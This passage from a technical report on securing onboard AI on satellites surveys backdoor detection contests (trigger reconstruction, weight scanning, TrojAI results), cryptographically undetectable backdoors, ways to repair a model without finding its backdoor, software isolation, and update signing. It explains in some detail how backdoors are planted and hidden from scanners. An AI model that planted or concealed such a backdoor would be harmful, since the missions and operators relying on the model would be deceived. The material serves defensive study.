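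Marzetta's program began with 35 simple shapes, such as steps, lines and waves, and tried each at five positions in the telemetry. It made small changes to the best one, such as stretching or tilting it, then used the model's weights to adjust the individual values. Throughout, it searched for a pattern that strongly changed the forecast and that the forecast closely copied. Close copying alone was not enough, because a model copies an empty pattern perfectly. The program then applied the fixed-point method and set any channel with only tiny values to zero.

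The two best teams both found that trying a pattern at several positions made the results much more accurate. Kotowski and colleagues also consider removing unaffected channels a key step for getting below 0.10.

The remaining errors varied. The second-placed team smoothed its answers, which removed noise but blurred a jagged trigger. The third-placed team produced very clean shapes but badly underestimated the height of a large square wave. Some models also reacted to a trigger that had shifted slightly in time, so the search scored several positions almost equally well. These errors matter less for a security check than the ranking suggests, because an engineer could recognise a square wave of the wrong height and ask why the model repeats it.

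### What made the contest easier than a real check

The contestants knew how long each trigger was, which an auditor normally would not. At the winner's average of about 17 minutes per model, repeating the search for every length from 1 to 400 readings would take almost five days for each model. An auditor could try only a few lengths or use the faster second-placed method, but either would increase the risk of missing a trigger.

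They also knew that each backdoor copied its trigger into the forecast, and the winning methods all relied on this. A different search would be needed to find a backdoor that made the model forecast a falling battery voltage in response to a certain temperature pattern. Each poisoned model had only one trigger, with a relatively simple shape. Marzetta assumed people had drawn the triggers by hand, and estimated the triggers' likely size from an example in the contest instructions. One trigger was a random oscillation, included to defeat this sort of guessing, but a few leading teams still reconstructed it accurately.

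The choice of triggers also favoured the contestants. The organisers discarded triggers that didn't produce a strong response from the model, and tried to avoid shapes whose position in time would be ambiguous. An attacker would also want a trigger that works, but wouldn't discard one because it was hard to reconstruct.

Contestants had a clean reference model and a large clean dataset. A mission that fine-tunes its own forecaster and trusts the previous version could realistically have both, but a mission that buys a model could not if the supplier provides only the finished weights.

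The contest is weak evidence about false alarms, because only one of the 45 models had no trigger. The three best teams handled it correctly, but the second-placed team did so by entering zeros by hand after its program repeatedly failed to settle on an answer. Even for a fully automatic method, passing this one test would show only that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

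All 45 models were for use on the ground, and none has flown. The results are most relevant to forecasting models that advise controllers, because the label from a cloud filter or the torques from a wheel controller need not resemble the trigger. Still, the contest shows that a small search on ordinary hardware can recover the trigger of a model whose accuracy looks normal. A mission that regularly retrains a forecaster could feasibly run such a search before each upload.

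### Scanning the weights

Another kind of scanner examines the weights without running the model. Planting a backdoor changes the weights in ways that may be detectable. The scanner calculates statistics such as the average, spread and largest values of each layer's weights, and passes them to a classifier trained on many networks known to be clean or poisoned.

The largest public comparison comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The US standards institute NIST gave competing teams sets of clean and poisoned models without saying which was which. The table shows AUC results that Reese and colleagues report for the two approaches. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

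| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–2022 | – | 0.86 to 0.93 (best team in each round) |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detectors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

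Trigger reconstruction worked better on object detectors, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. Weight analysis was usually faster. In six of the seven rounds with reported times, it checked the whole set of models in 9 to 50 minutes. In the other round, which tested object detectors, it took 34 hours.

Weight analysis may suit some onboard models because it works best on small networks. Storing a hidden rule changes each weight more in a network with few spare weights than in a large one, which can spread the change across many weights. Of the models in the table, the game-playing agents are closest to InnoCube's controller, since both learn by reinforcement learning. But moving around a simple simulated world is very different from turning a satellite, so the high scores don't apply directly to the controller.

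A scanner's false-alarm rate depends on the suspicion score at which a team chooses to flag a model, so the AUC alone does not give that rate. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. As a rough guide, suppose that the scores of clean and poisoned models follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 90 per cent of poisoned models, a scanner with an AUC of 0.93 would then have to flag about 21 per cent of clean ones. At 0.99 it would flag about 2 per cent, and at 0.75 about 63 per cent.

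If one delivered model in 100 had a backdoor, a buyer who scanned 10,000 models would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones. At a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent, the scan would also flag about 2,080 clean models, so only about 4 per cent of the alarms would be real. A mission that scans one model a month can investigate every alarm, but a mission that treated each alarm as proof of an attack would reject many good models.

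Scanners also do worse on models unlike those they trained on. The TrojAI evaluators ran detectors from three rounds of image classifiers on the models from the other rounds. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one group's later entries carried over better. Some early entries scored very well on their training models and badly on new ones. A supplier's scanner results on street-sign classifiers are therefore poor evidence of how well the scanner would work on a network that reads infrared images of forests.

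### Scanning language models

The perfect scores for language models in the table conflict with the TrojAI report's own summary, which calls these models a security crisis and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The triggers probably explain the difference. The 2024 round used a fixed set of poisoned models made by the organisers, but an attacker could use an abstract subject or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and no scanner can try every possible text to find it.

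*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an October preprint, shows in more detail how reconstruction fails as triggers become more complicated. Kaneko planted triggers in four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including one from the Gemma family. Each trigger worked only if a text contained all of a set of secret strings. An existing tool called Piccolo searched each model for likely strings, and the model's responses then showed which texts activated the backdoor. The defender used those texts to train a second model to recognise the trigger.

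With one or two strings, the texts from the search were as useful as texts labelled with the attacker's own rule. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many texts. Some runs failed with nine strings even when given 10,000 examples, and most failed with ten. Kaneko also gave the search the exact sentence that the backdoor would produce, but an operator checking a model that describes satellite images would not know what wrong description to look for.

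Some researchers look at a model's internal activity instead. The TrojAI evaluators measured attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier word as it writes the next. In poisoned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the trigger word received unusually high attention. The evaluators already knew the trigger and put it in the prompt, so the experiment helps explain how a backdoor works but doesn't show how to find an unknown one.

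### When the scanner finds something

A reconstructed pattern may be an ordinary fault rather than a planted trigger. TrojAI found that clean models often learn false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and that these shortcuts can act like triggers. The programme calls them natural trojans. A fire detector might learn that a certain kind of factory roof means "no fire" because every roof of that kind in its training images was cold.

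The team should try the pattern on the previous version of the model. If only the new version reacts, the cause probably lies in the latest round of training, and the records for that round show which data to examine. If both versions react, the pattern may be a normal feature of the spacecraft or an older backdoor. For a telemetry model, the command log can help distinguish the two.

If a small pattern makes the model miss fires, the team should correct the model whether or not somebody planted the pattern. An attacker who discovers a natural shortcut can exploit it just as well as a planted one. The pattern's origin affects how the team treats the supplier, but it may not affect the decision to upload.

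A scan that finds nothing is harder to interpret, but the team can make it more informative by testing the scanner on copies of the model it plans to upload. Engineers fine-tune some copies on clean data with different random seeds, plant known triggers in others, and have someone who doesn't know which is which run the scanner. If the scanner flags none of 60 clean copies, its false-alarm rate on such models is below about 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If it finds the triggers in all 60 poisoned copies, its miss rate is also below about 5 per cent at the same confidence, but only for the kinds of trigger the engineers planted.

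Testing with poisoned copies of the model takes little compute for a controller of a few hundred kilobytes and a lot for a language model with billions of weights. The engineers should make the copies on a separate computer, label them and delete them afterwards, because a mix-up would put a working backdoor into the upload queue.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They gave two kinds of construction, with different guarantees.

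The first method works with any classifier. The attacker adds a digital signature checker to the model and keeps the secret key. If part of an input contains a valid signature, the checker gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. To find an input that triggers the checker, a tester would have to forge a signature, so no amount of testing within a realistic computing time would reveal a difference from the clean model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption.

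Reading the weights may still expose this backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide the checker. An engineer who compares the model with its declared design might notice extra parts that do nothing useful. However, a few rounds of fine-tuning are not a reliable way to remove the backdoor. The paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

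The second kind of backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose weights the training program draws at random and then leaves unchanged. The attacker trains the network correctly on unaltered data but replaces the random weights with others that conceal a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to any input flips the answer. For one version of the network, telling the attacker's weights from random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be impractical. A second version relies on a different problem, also believed to be hard.

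This stronger proof does not cover deep networks built the usual way, where training adjusts every layer. The paper left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The attacker also reveals the secret the first time they use it, because anyone who obtains both the triggered input and the original can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference.

The result means that no scanner can guarantee to find every backdoor in every model. The backdoors in the TrojAI and ESA tests were detectable, however, and the result doesn't imply that real ones usually aren't. It also gives a reason to control the random numbers used in training. Recording the seed makes a run repeatable, but it isn't enough if a dishonest trainer chose the seed. The customer can supply the seed, or the customer and supplier can each contribute part of it so that neither controls it alone.

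### How far the 2022 result reaches

Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison training labels cannot create a backdoor with this kind of protection. In such an attack, the training program has to learn the hidden rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too well encrypted for anyone to learn from examples, the training program can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

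The experiments are consistent with the argument. In one, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models recognised the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule used a cryptographic key spread over all 16 positions, both the attacker's and the defender's models were about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing.

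The labelling contractor's employee who marked burning forests as free of fire could plant a backdoor, but could not give it cryptographic protection through the labels alone. A supplier who edits the weights or controls the random numbers could add that protection.

The proof applies to a defender who already has typical examples of the trigger, but a mission normally has none before upload. The result is more useful after an incident, when operators may have a set of images that produced wrong answers. They could then train a detector for the whole family of triggers instead of blocking known images one at a time.

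### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to disable a backdoor without first detecting it. The 2022 paper proposed smoothing, in which the computer adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages the model's answers. A trigger that depends on a tiny change to the input then loses its effect, provided the noise is larger than the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

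Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another weakness of smoothing. It assumes that the model answers correctly on most inputs close to the real one, but whoever built the model can make it wrong on all of them. If a fire detector is wrong about a picture of a valley and every slightly altered copy, the average of its answers will be wrong too.

Their alternative never gives the model the input that the attacker has prepared for. For example, a program might add numbers and keep only the last two digits, but give wrong answers for some secret pairs. To add 27 and 45 safely, a user picks a random number, say 60. The program adds 60 to 27, giving 87, and subtracts 60 from 45, giving -15, which wraps around to 85. It then adds 87 and 85, giving 172, and keeps 72. This is the correct answer for 27 plus 45, even though the program was never given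 that pair.

If the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs, the three steps together fail at most about 39 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns whether any pairs were corrupted or which ones.

The same technique works for a trained model only if the true relationship between inputs and answers has a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works for relationships close to a linear formula or a polynomial, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. A dishonest supplier can't break this assumption by altering the model, because the assumption is about the real world. A fault alarm that depends on a few telemetry conditions might qualify, but recognising clouds or ships in a photograph almost certainly would not. Where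 the relationship is that simple, a team might do better to train its own small model than to buy one. The defence also runs the model several times for each answer, which uses more of a satellite's power.

TrojAI tested repairs that make no such assumption but also give no proof. Each repair's score is the share of the backdoor's effect it removes multiplied by the share of normal performance it preserves, so a perfect repair scores 1. On image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored at least 0.94. It corrects the model's internal values as each image passes through, and it was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned. A mission would need a similar collection of clean and poisoned models of its own kind, and the spacecraft would have to run the correction as well as the model.

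Repairs to language models did much worse. The leading entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time. Another entry reduced that to about 41 per cent, but its repaired models scored 25 per cent on a four-choice general-knowledge test, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of triggers as unsolved.

If a scan finds a trigger, retraining from a version that predates the trigger is safer than repairing the poisoned weights. The team would also have to sign, convert and test the repaired model as a new file.

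## Limiting what a model or supplied component can do on board

If a model with a backdoor gets past every earlier check and runs on a satellite, the harm it can do depends partly on what the rest of the spacecraft does with its outputs. A weights file only turns inputs into outputs, so if the output is a label such as "fire" or "no fire", the backdoor can only produce wrong labels. The application, which is the program that runs the model, can also send messages, use memory and make requests to the operating system, and the model's supplier may have written it. Engineers therefore need to limit both the commands that a model's output can lead to and what the application can access.

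### What an application on the software bus can reach

More than 40 NASA missions have used the agency's cFS, according to *JSC's Experience with core Flight System (cFS)* (Swartwout, 2025). On a spacecraft that uses it, one application might run the camera, another the radio and another the reaction wheels. They exchange data and commands over a software bus. Every message carries a number that identifies its type, and each application subscribes to the types it needs. When the camera application sends a message about a new image, the bus delivers it to every application subscribed to that type. Engineers can therefore add an application without rewriting the others.

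*Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) found that this design restricts applications very little. The bus checks a message's format, but not which application sent it or whether that application should be sending it. All the applications share one region of memory. The standard interface they need for routine messages also lets them restart one another or change the spacecraft's clock. cFS's encryption component protects only the radio link.

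Ordinary interface tests don't reveal this excess access because they only check that a component sends the right messages in the right format and responds to the right commands. A supplied fire-detection application could pass them all and still be able to command the reaction wheels. A reviewer can ask engineers to replace the supplied application with a harmless stand-in that attempts actions the real one should never need. On an unmodified cFS system, many of those attempts will succeed because of a fault in the spacecraft's design, so their success isn't evidence against the supplier.

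Two simulator studies from the University of New Mexico explored what a dishonest supplier could do with such access. *SpyChain* (Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues, 2025) simulated malicious supplied components that leaked telemetry and disrupted a satellite's operations. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) simulated one that passed integration and then reported false sensor readings, which the ground software accepted as genuine. Both studies used NASA's NOS3 satellite simulator, and neither attacked an AI model. Both assumed that the attacker was an insider with detailed knowledge of the satellite's software, and *Silent Subversion* does not estimate how often an attacker would have such knowledge.

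*Trust Without Boundaries* used the same simulator. Each of the 18 components in the simulator's default setup, including the AI platform OnAIR, was open to at least one of the five kinds of misuse the researchers tried. The tests began with malicious code already on board, so they measure how far a compromise could spread, not how likely one is. A real mission may also have protections the simulator lacks.

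Switching to another framework would not solve the problem by itself. Vanlyssel and colleagues compared cFS with four other frameworks, relying mainly on the frameworks' documentation. F Prime, which NASA used on its Mars helicopter, and CORDET-C2, which ESA used on its CHEOPS telescope, usually run their components together, as cFS does. KubOS and ESA's NanoSat MO Framework run each application as a separate process, which normally has its own memory, but they leave further restrictions to each mission. None of the five reliably verifies which application made a request and checks that request against mandatory permissions.

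### The OPS-SAT exercise

ESA let outside teams try experimental software in orbit on its OPS-SAT satellite, which used the NanoSat MO Framework. In April 2023, ESA and a team from the defence company Thales presented the results of a security exercise on the satellite.

According to Thales, four security researchers started with an experimenter's standard access rights. They uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a weakness, which they later used to reach the control layer of the satellite's software, normally closed to experimenters. ESA reports that they then replaced a camera image and turned the satellite away from its normal direction.

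An experimenter's application was not supposed to replace images or turn the satellite. The satellite's software was meant to keep experiments away from the controls, but flaws in it let the team reach them. For onboard AI, replacing an image matters as much as turning the satellite, because altered images can make even a sound model fail.

ESA kept control in several ways. The team first tested its software and procedures on an identical copy of the satellite at ESA's control centre. In orbit, the experiment ran entirely in working memory, which ESA reset afterwards to clear the altered software. ESA knew in advance what the team would do and had access to the satellite throughout. OPS-SAT also had a built-in health monitor, and its designers had made sure operators could always return it to a safe state.

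The conditions favoured the attackers, who had advance information about the satellite's inner workings and could practise on the ground copy. ESA says this method no longer works and that no other ESA satellite lets outside teams run software. Some commercial satellites host other organisations' software, as Loft Orbital's do for JPL. Their operators have more reason than most to check for the same flaws, although the exercise doesn't show that their satellites have them.

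Kratos' *Analysis of Thales' Successful Compromise of ESA OPS-SAT Experiment*, which presents the view of the industry group Space ISAC, recommends vulnerability assessment, onboard intrusion detection and segmentation, which means dividing a system so that access to one part doesn't give access to the rest.

### Separate computers and partitions

The simplest way to segment a satellite is to run the model on a separate payload computer with a restricted link to the flight computer. The link might accept only fire alerts and reports on the payload computer's health. A malicious application on that computer could then send false alerts but could not directly command the reaction wheels or the radio. A second computer adds mass, wiring and power use, although many satellites with an AI chip already have one. The link needs as much attention as the computer, because the separation achieves little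 if the link accepts every type of bus message.

If there is room for only one computer, engineers can divide it into partitions. A separation kernel, a small layer of software beneath everything else, gives each partition its own memory and share of processor time. *A Combined Dependability and Security Approach for Third Party Software* (Rico and Hann, 2016) proposes running bought or open-source software in its own partition, where it cannot read or change the memory of other partitions. A failure can still spread within a partition. If engineers put the fire model in the same partition as the program that reports the camera's health, one fault could disable both.

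Partitions must also share processor time fairly. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021), a study of aircraft computers, requires that no partition exceed its share of any resource, even in the worst case. This is difficult on multicore processors because the cores commonly share connections to memory, and heavy work on one core can delay a program on another. An AI accelerator that reads and writes memory directly may also bypass the kernel's separation of partitions unless the hardware restricts its access.

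Once engineers have demonstrated that partitions are well isolated from one another, they can add a new one without repeating every test on the existing ones. A mission that replaces its model every few months could likewise avoid a good deal of testing.

Adapting existing flight software takes effort, however. *Porting Magnetite* (2025) describes moving cFS onto seL4, a very small kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. seL4 comes without drivers or system services, so the team had to supply services for timing, networking and logging. SwRI, the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, has a project to authenticate every message, divide cFS into isolated segments on seL4, and study how much these changes slow down a small onboard computer. The segments matter because cFS applications can still interfere with each other if they all share one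 partition.

### Least privilege and lists of permitted messages

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. In examples from Bailey, the thermal-control program cannot command the propulsion system, and a payload application can read its own data but not the spacecraft's logs or telemetry. Engineers can write these permissions as a list of the message types each application may send and receive. The fire application's list might allow it only to receive images and send alerts. The team should sign the list so that the flight computer can reject an altered copy at start-up.

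*SpyChain* describes a prototype of part of this, with two controls that worked in a simulator. The first checked each request to receive a message type against an allowlist, and refused and logged any request for a type not on the list. The second counted messages over a short period, held back any above a threshold such as 100, and logged a warning. Both ran inside the application they were meant to restrain, so a dishonest supplier could leave them out. On a real satellite, the bus or another program outside the supplier's control would have to enforce them.

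The bus can't enforce a list of permissions unless it can identify which application sent a message. cFS gives each application an identity number, but receivers can't reliably match a message to that number. Developers could add a cryptographic tag to every message, though this would use some processor time and power. The tags would also depend on memory isolation, because an application that shares memory with another might read its secret key. A valid tag proves only where a message came from, so a compromised camera application could still send a false image with a valid tag.

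The third *SpyChain* defence was a filter on system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. The researchers ran into compatibility and start-up problems and did not fully integrate the filter with the simulator, so there is weaker evidence for it than for the other two defences. The filter was meant to shut down any process that made a forbidden request. On a cFS system where all the applications run in one process, that could shut down the flight software.

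Even a working list of permissions can block legitimate actions. Engineers have to find out what each application needs in rare emergencies as well as in normal use, since a missing entry could block a recovery command. A rate limit of 100 alerts could hold back real warnings on a day with several hundred fires, so the program that enforces the limit should store the extra alerts and send them later instead of deleting them.

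### Comparing independent sensors

Permissions don't help when a component sends false information in a message it is allowed to send. *Silent Subversion* proposes comparing a sensor's readings with those of other sensors, or with a physical model of how the satellite should be moving, but does not test either method. For example, a star tracker works out the satellite's orientation from pictures of the stars, while gyroscopes measure how fast the satellite is turning. If the star tracker reports a 10-degree turn during a minute in which the gyroscopes measured almost none, at least one of them is wrong, and a Sun sensor may help identify which.

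A false star-tracker reading is harder to detect if it shifts as slowly as the gyroscope drifts, because the mismatch can look like the normal buildup of small gyroscope errors. The data from the two sensors also needs to stay independent until the comparison, since an application that handles both can alter both.

Many small satellites have only one star tracker, and another would add mass, cost and power use. *Silent Subversion* suggests moving the heavier calculations to the ground when the onboard computer can't manage them, although operators would then learn of a false reading only after a pass. It also advises against letting a single sensor trigger disruptive action. Otherwise, one false reading could put a healthy satellite into safe mode.

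### A simple checker for the model's commands

A checker is a small conventional program that sits between a model and the hardware. It checks each command the model proposes against fixed limits, then either passes the command on or rejects it. A satellite could use both a checker and InnoCube's Safety Cage, which acts later, once the satellite has gone outside its limits.

A checker is useful mainly because reviewers can read all of it and test it thoroughly, which they can't do with a large neural network. Rico and Hann require monitors and guards to stay outside the partition that holds third-party software, because a checker can't reliably limit an application that can rewrite it. The checker also needs its own sensor data. If it is meant to keep the camera from pointing at the Sun but gets the Sun's position from the model's application, a false position will defeat it.

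Limits on individual commands are not enough. Suppose the checker allows the model to turn the satellite by up to 20 degrees for up to five minutes at a time. Eighteen permitted requests would fill a 90-minute orbit and leave no time for the satellite's normal survey. A second rule could limit model-requested pointing to 15 minutes per orbit, but a backdoored model could still use those minutes to point the satellite away from a fire just as it passed over.

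Tighter limits would reduce that risk but also prevent some useful observations, such as images of a fire 25 degrees off the satellite's path. The team must also decide what the satellite does after a rejection. Usually it can continue its normal survey, so with a faulty model the mission would lose some extra images but the spacecraft would not be endangered.

The case for checkers rests mostly on engineering reasoning. Rico and Hann wrote about ordinary software, and InnoCube's team flew the Safety Cage with a controller they had trained themselves and had no reason to think was backdoored. A mission could get better evidence by planting a backdoor in a ground copy of its model and recording which harmful commands get past the checker.

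### Two versions of the fire satellite

In one version of the fire-reporting satellite, the model only labels images. In the other, it can also turn the satellite for a closer look at a suspected fire. The table compares the harm that a bad model or its application could do in each version under the limits described above.

| Possible harm | Model only labels images | Model can also point the satellite | Limit that helps | What remains |
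|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing fire labels | Yes | Yes | None of these | The whole problem |
| Camera looks away from a fire | No | Yes | Checker with a time limit | Up to 15 minutes per orbit |
| Camera faces the Sun, or the solar panels face away from it | No | Yes | Checker with forbidden directions and a minimum battery level | Little, if the checker has its own sensor data |
| Application commands other equipment | Yes, on unmodified cFS | Yes, on unmodified cFS | Separate computer or partition, with permissions enforced outside the application | Flaws in the link, kernel or permission list |
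| Too many alerts fill the radio link | Yes | Yes | Message-rate limit | Some real alerts arrive late |
| Application slows down other programs | Yes | Yes | Separate computer, or a partition with a fixed share of processor time | The model's own work may still be late |

The model can still produce false labels in both versions, because none of these limits checks whether a forest is burning. The operators still have to compare the alerts with reports from other satellites and ground crews. Missed fires are harder to investigate if the model can point the satellite, because it can turn the camera away and leave no image to examine later.

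A model that only labels images may still steer the satellite indirectly. If another program automatically turns the camera towards every area labelled "fire", false labels will move the spacecraft, so that program's commands need a checker too. The reviewer should trace each label to every program and person that acts on it.

A compromise is to let the model choose from a list of, say, 50 areas that operators have approved, while conventional software calculates the turn. The model's output is a number from 0 (stay on course) to 50, and engineers can simulate the turn to each area in advance. The satellite could no longer take a closer look at fires outside those areas, which may be acceptable if operators update the list as the fire season moves from region to region.

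The team should settle these choices before it fixes the hardware design. Hammadeh and colleagues warn that adding security to an old system is often extremely difficult or impossible, and that the monthly patches common in office computing don't suit spacecraft. Operators can't add a second computer to a satellite already in orbit, but they may be able to add a checker or a rate limit through a software update. They should test the update on a ground copy first, because a badly chosen limit could block the commands they need to correct it.

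## Building, signing and sending an update

Operators can add a checker after launch over the radio link, but an attacker could use the same link to remove one. An update usually passes through several teams and computers on its way to the spacecraft, and an attacker who controls any of them may be able to change what arrives. The table shows the path of a new fire-detection model from the build computer to the satellite.

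| Step | What a compromise could change | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The tools add code, or alter weights, without any engineer's knowledge | A second team repeats the build or conversion on separate machines and compares hashes |
| Review | The reviewers approve one file and another goes forward | Reviewers record the hash of the file they tested, not only its name and version |
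| Signing | An attacker steals the key, or slips a bad file into the signing queue | Several people must sign, and each compares the hash with the test record |
| Ground storage | Someone swaps in a different file, or an old one with a valid signature | Onboard signature check and version counter |
| Control centre | An intruder sends another file, picks the wrong satellite or holds the update back | Onboard signature check, a signed list of target satellites, and telemetry reporting the installed version |
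| Antenna | An intruder alters, drops or repeats parts of the transmission | Link authentication and the onboard signature check |
| Onboard storage | Radiation or another application changes the file after it arrives | The spacecraft recomputes the hash before each start |
| Verification | A faulty or disabled checking program accepts any file | Engineers send invalid files to a ground copy of the satellite |
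| Activation | The model starts at a bad moment, or with the old model's settings | A separately approved command, and a signed list of the parts that must change together |

The onboard signature check still works if attackers control every computer between the signers and the antenna. However, it can't correct a mistake by the signers, who may unknowingly approve a model corrupted during training or building.

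### Protecting the link and signing the update

Space Data Link Security is a standard from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), where space agencies agree on common radio formats. Commands travel to a spacecraft in short blocks called frames, and the standard adds a security header and trailer to each one. The ground and the spacecraft share a secret key, which they can use to encrypt the frame, authenticate it, or both. Authentication adds a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the frame. A sequence number lets the spacecraft reject an earlier frame that someone has recorded and sent again.

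Link protection starts at the ground computer that holds the link key and ends when the spacecraft unpacks the frame. An intruder who controls that computer can send any file with valid link protection. If updates must also be signed with a key the intruder can't reach, the spacecraft rejects the intruder's file, but the intruder can still block the genuine update. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, similarly write that if whoever writes the software for a small internet-connected device signs it, a compromised storage site or relay can do no worse than deny service.

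A spacecraft needs both signed updates and an authenticated command link, because signing updates doesn't protect everyday commands such as "turn" or "switch off the transmitter". Engineers can test the two protections separately on a ground copy of the spacecraft, which should reject both an unsigned update sent over an authenticated link and a signed update sent over an unauthenticated one.

The software that protects the link can also have flaws. Hammadeh and colleagues list three 2024 vulnerabilities in CryptoLib, NASA's open-source implementation of the standard, each with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

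### What researchers found in three satellites

A team led by Johannes Willbold at Ruhr University Bochum obtained the flight software of three satellites and looked for ways to take control of them (Willbold 2023, *Houston, We Have a Problem*). The satellites were ESTCube-1, a 1.3-kilogram Estonian satellite that stopped operating in 2015; ESA's OPS-SAT; and Flying Laptop, a 120-kilogram satellite from the University of Stuttgart.

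ESTCube-1 had no protection on its commands, and some of them could write directly to its memory. Anyone with a suitable ground station could have installed new software permanently. Researchers demonstrated the takeover on a laboratory rebuild with the same type of microcontroller.

One of OPS-SAT's two radio links was unprotected because its developers had switched off the available encryption and authentication when they compiled the software. The satellite also installed new flight software without requiring a signature. A setting was supposed to block critical commands, including software changes, but an ordinary command could change that setting. Researchers reproduced a takeover of OPS-SAT's flight software in an emulator, a program that imitates the satellite's computer.

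Another OPS-SAT flaw matters more for onboard AI. The flight computer received commands from the protected radio and the payload computer over the same internal connection, and did not distinguish between them. An attacker who had taken over the payload computer could therefore have replaced the flight software without using the command radio. Requiring a signature would have stopped the replacement, but better link protection would not have. Another researcher had shown that an experiment could escape its restrictions and take over the payload computer through flaws that ESA has since fixed.

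Flying Laptop encrypted its commands but, as far as the team could tell, did not authenticate them. With some kinds of encryption, an attacker can change a command by altering the encrypted text, without knowing the key. The team had only the code to study and could not test this on working equipment.

The study is strong evidence that these satellites lacked basic protections, but much weaker evidence about satellites in general. All three were university or technology-demonstration projects, and the team did not attack any of them in orbit. In an accompanying survey, 19 European professionals answered questions about 17 satellites. They reported measures against outside control for nine satellites and no such measures for three. For the other five, they did not know or would not say. Of the ten satellites under 50 kilograms, six used a custom command protocol and only one used a standard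 protocol. Of the five over 100 kilograms, four used a standard protocol, and respondents gave no answer for the fifth. A reviewer of a small satellite should therefore not assume that it uses the CCSDS link protection.

Little has been published about changes since then. The ESTCube team promised to fix the problems in ESTCube-2, but that satellite apparently never separated from its rocket after launch in October 2023. The teams behind OPS-SAT and Flying Laptop acknowledged the findings without describing any fixes, and OPS-SAT burned up in the atmosphere in 2024. According to Willbold, the developers of libcsp, the widely used communications library on OPS-SAT, say version 2 fixes several known weaknesses in its encryption and authentication. These changes concern particular products and don't show how many satellites now require signed updates. In 2025, ENISA still listed weak configuration,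 mainly a lack of cryptography, among the main problems of commercial satellites. Willbold (2026) calls the work the first systematic security analysis of real satellites and reports significant vulnerabilities in all those analyzed.

### Two attacks on the ground

In February 2022, attackers broke into the ground network that managed customers' modems for Viasat's KA-SAT broadband satellite and sent management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The satellite kept working. Willbold says this was not an attack on satellite firmware, although people often cite it in discussions of hacked satellites.

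The KA-SAT attack shows that an intruder in a trusted management system can disable many remote devices at once, but not that the same intruder could have changed the satellite's software. The attack still matters for update design because it relied on commands that could write to memory. If a spacecraft checks signatures in its update program but also accepts a general "write to memory" command, that command can be used to bypass the check. ESTCube-1 and Flying Laptop both had such a command. The team should remove these commands before launch or require the same approvals for them as for an update.

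The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, happened earlier in the supply chain. The attackers put malware on the build system. It swapped one source file while Orion was compiling and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as a routine update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then exploited a much smaller number, including about nine US federal agencies. NASA was reportedly one of them, but there is no public evidence that the attackers reached a spacecraft.

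A review of the stored source code would not have found the malware, and checking the signature would have confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds. Comparing the update with an independent build could have revealed the malware, if the second build system was clean. For onboard AI, repeating the weight conversion independently serves the same purpose.

Orion ran on ordinary office and data-centre networks, so the attack is better evidence about the ground segment than about spacecraft. A flight-software team may be better placed than SolarWinds was, because it releases less often and has time to compare two builds of each release. But a small team may have only one build computer and one person who understands it.

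### Dividing authority among several keys

A mission with a single signing key depends on one secret, which someone could steal, misuse or lose. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software, divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. *ASSURED* (2018), which adapts TUF to small devices, lists the roles as root, targets, snapshot and timestamp.

- **Targets** signs the list of approved files, with their sizes and hashes.
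- **Snapshot** signs a record of which lists belong together, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one.
- **Timestamp** signs a short notice identifying the latest snapshot. The notice expires quickly and needs frequent renewal.
- **Root** signs the list of keys that the other roles may use.

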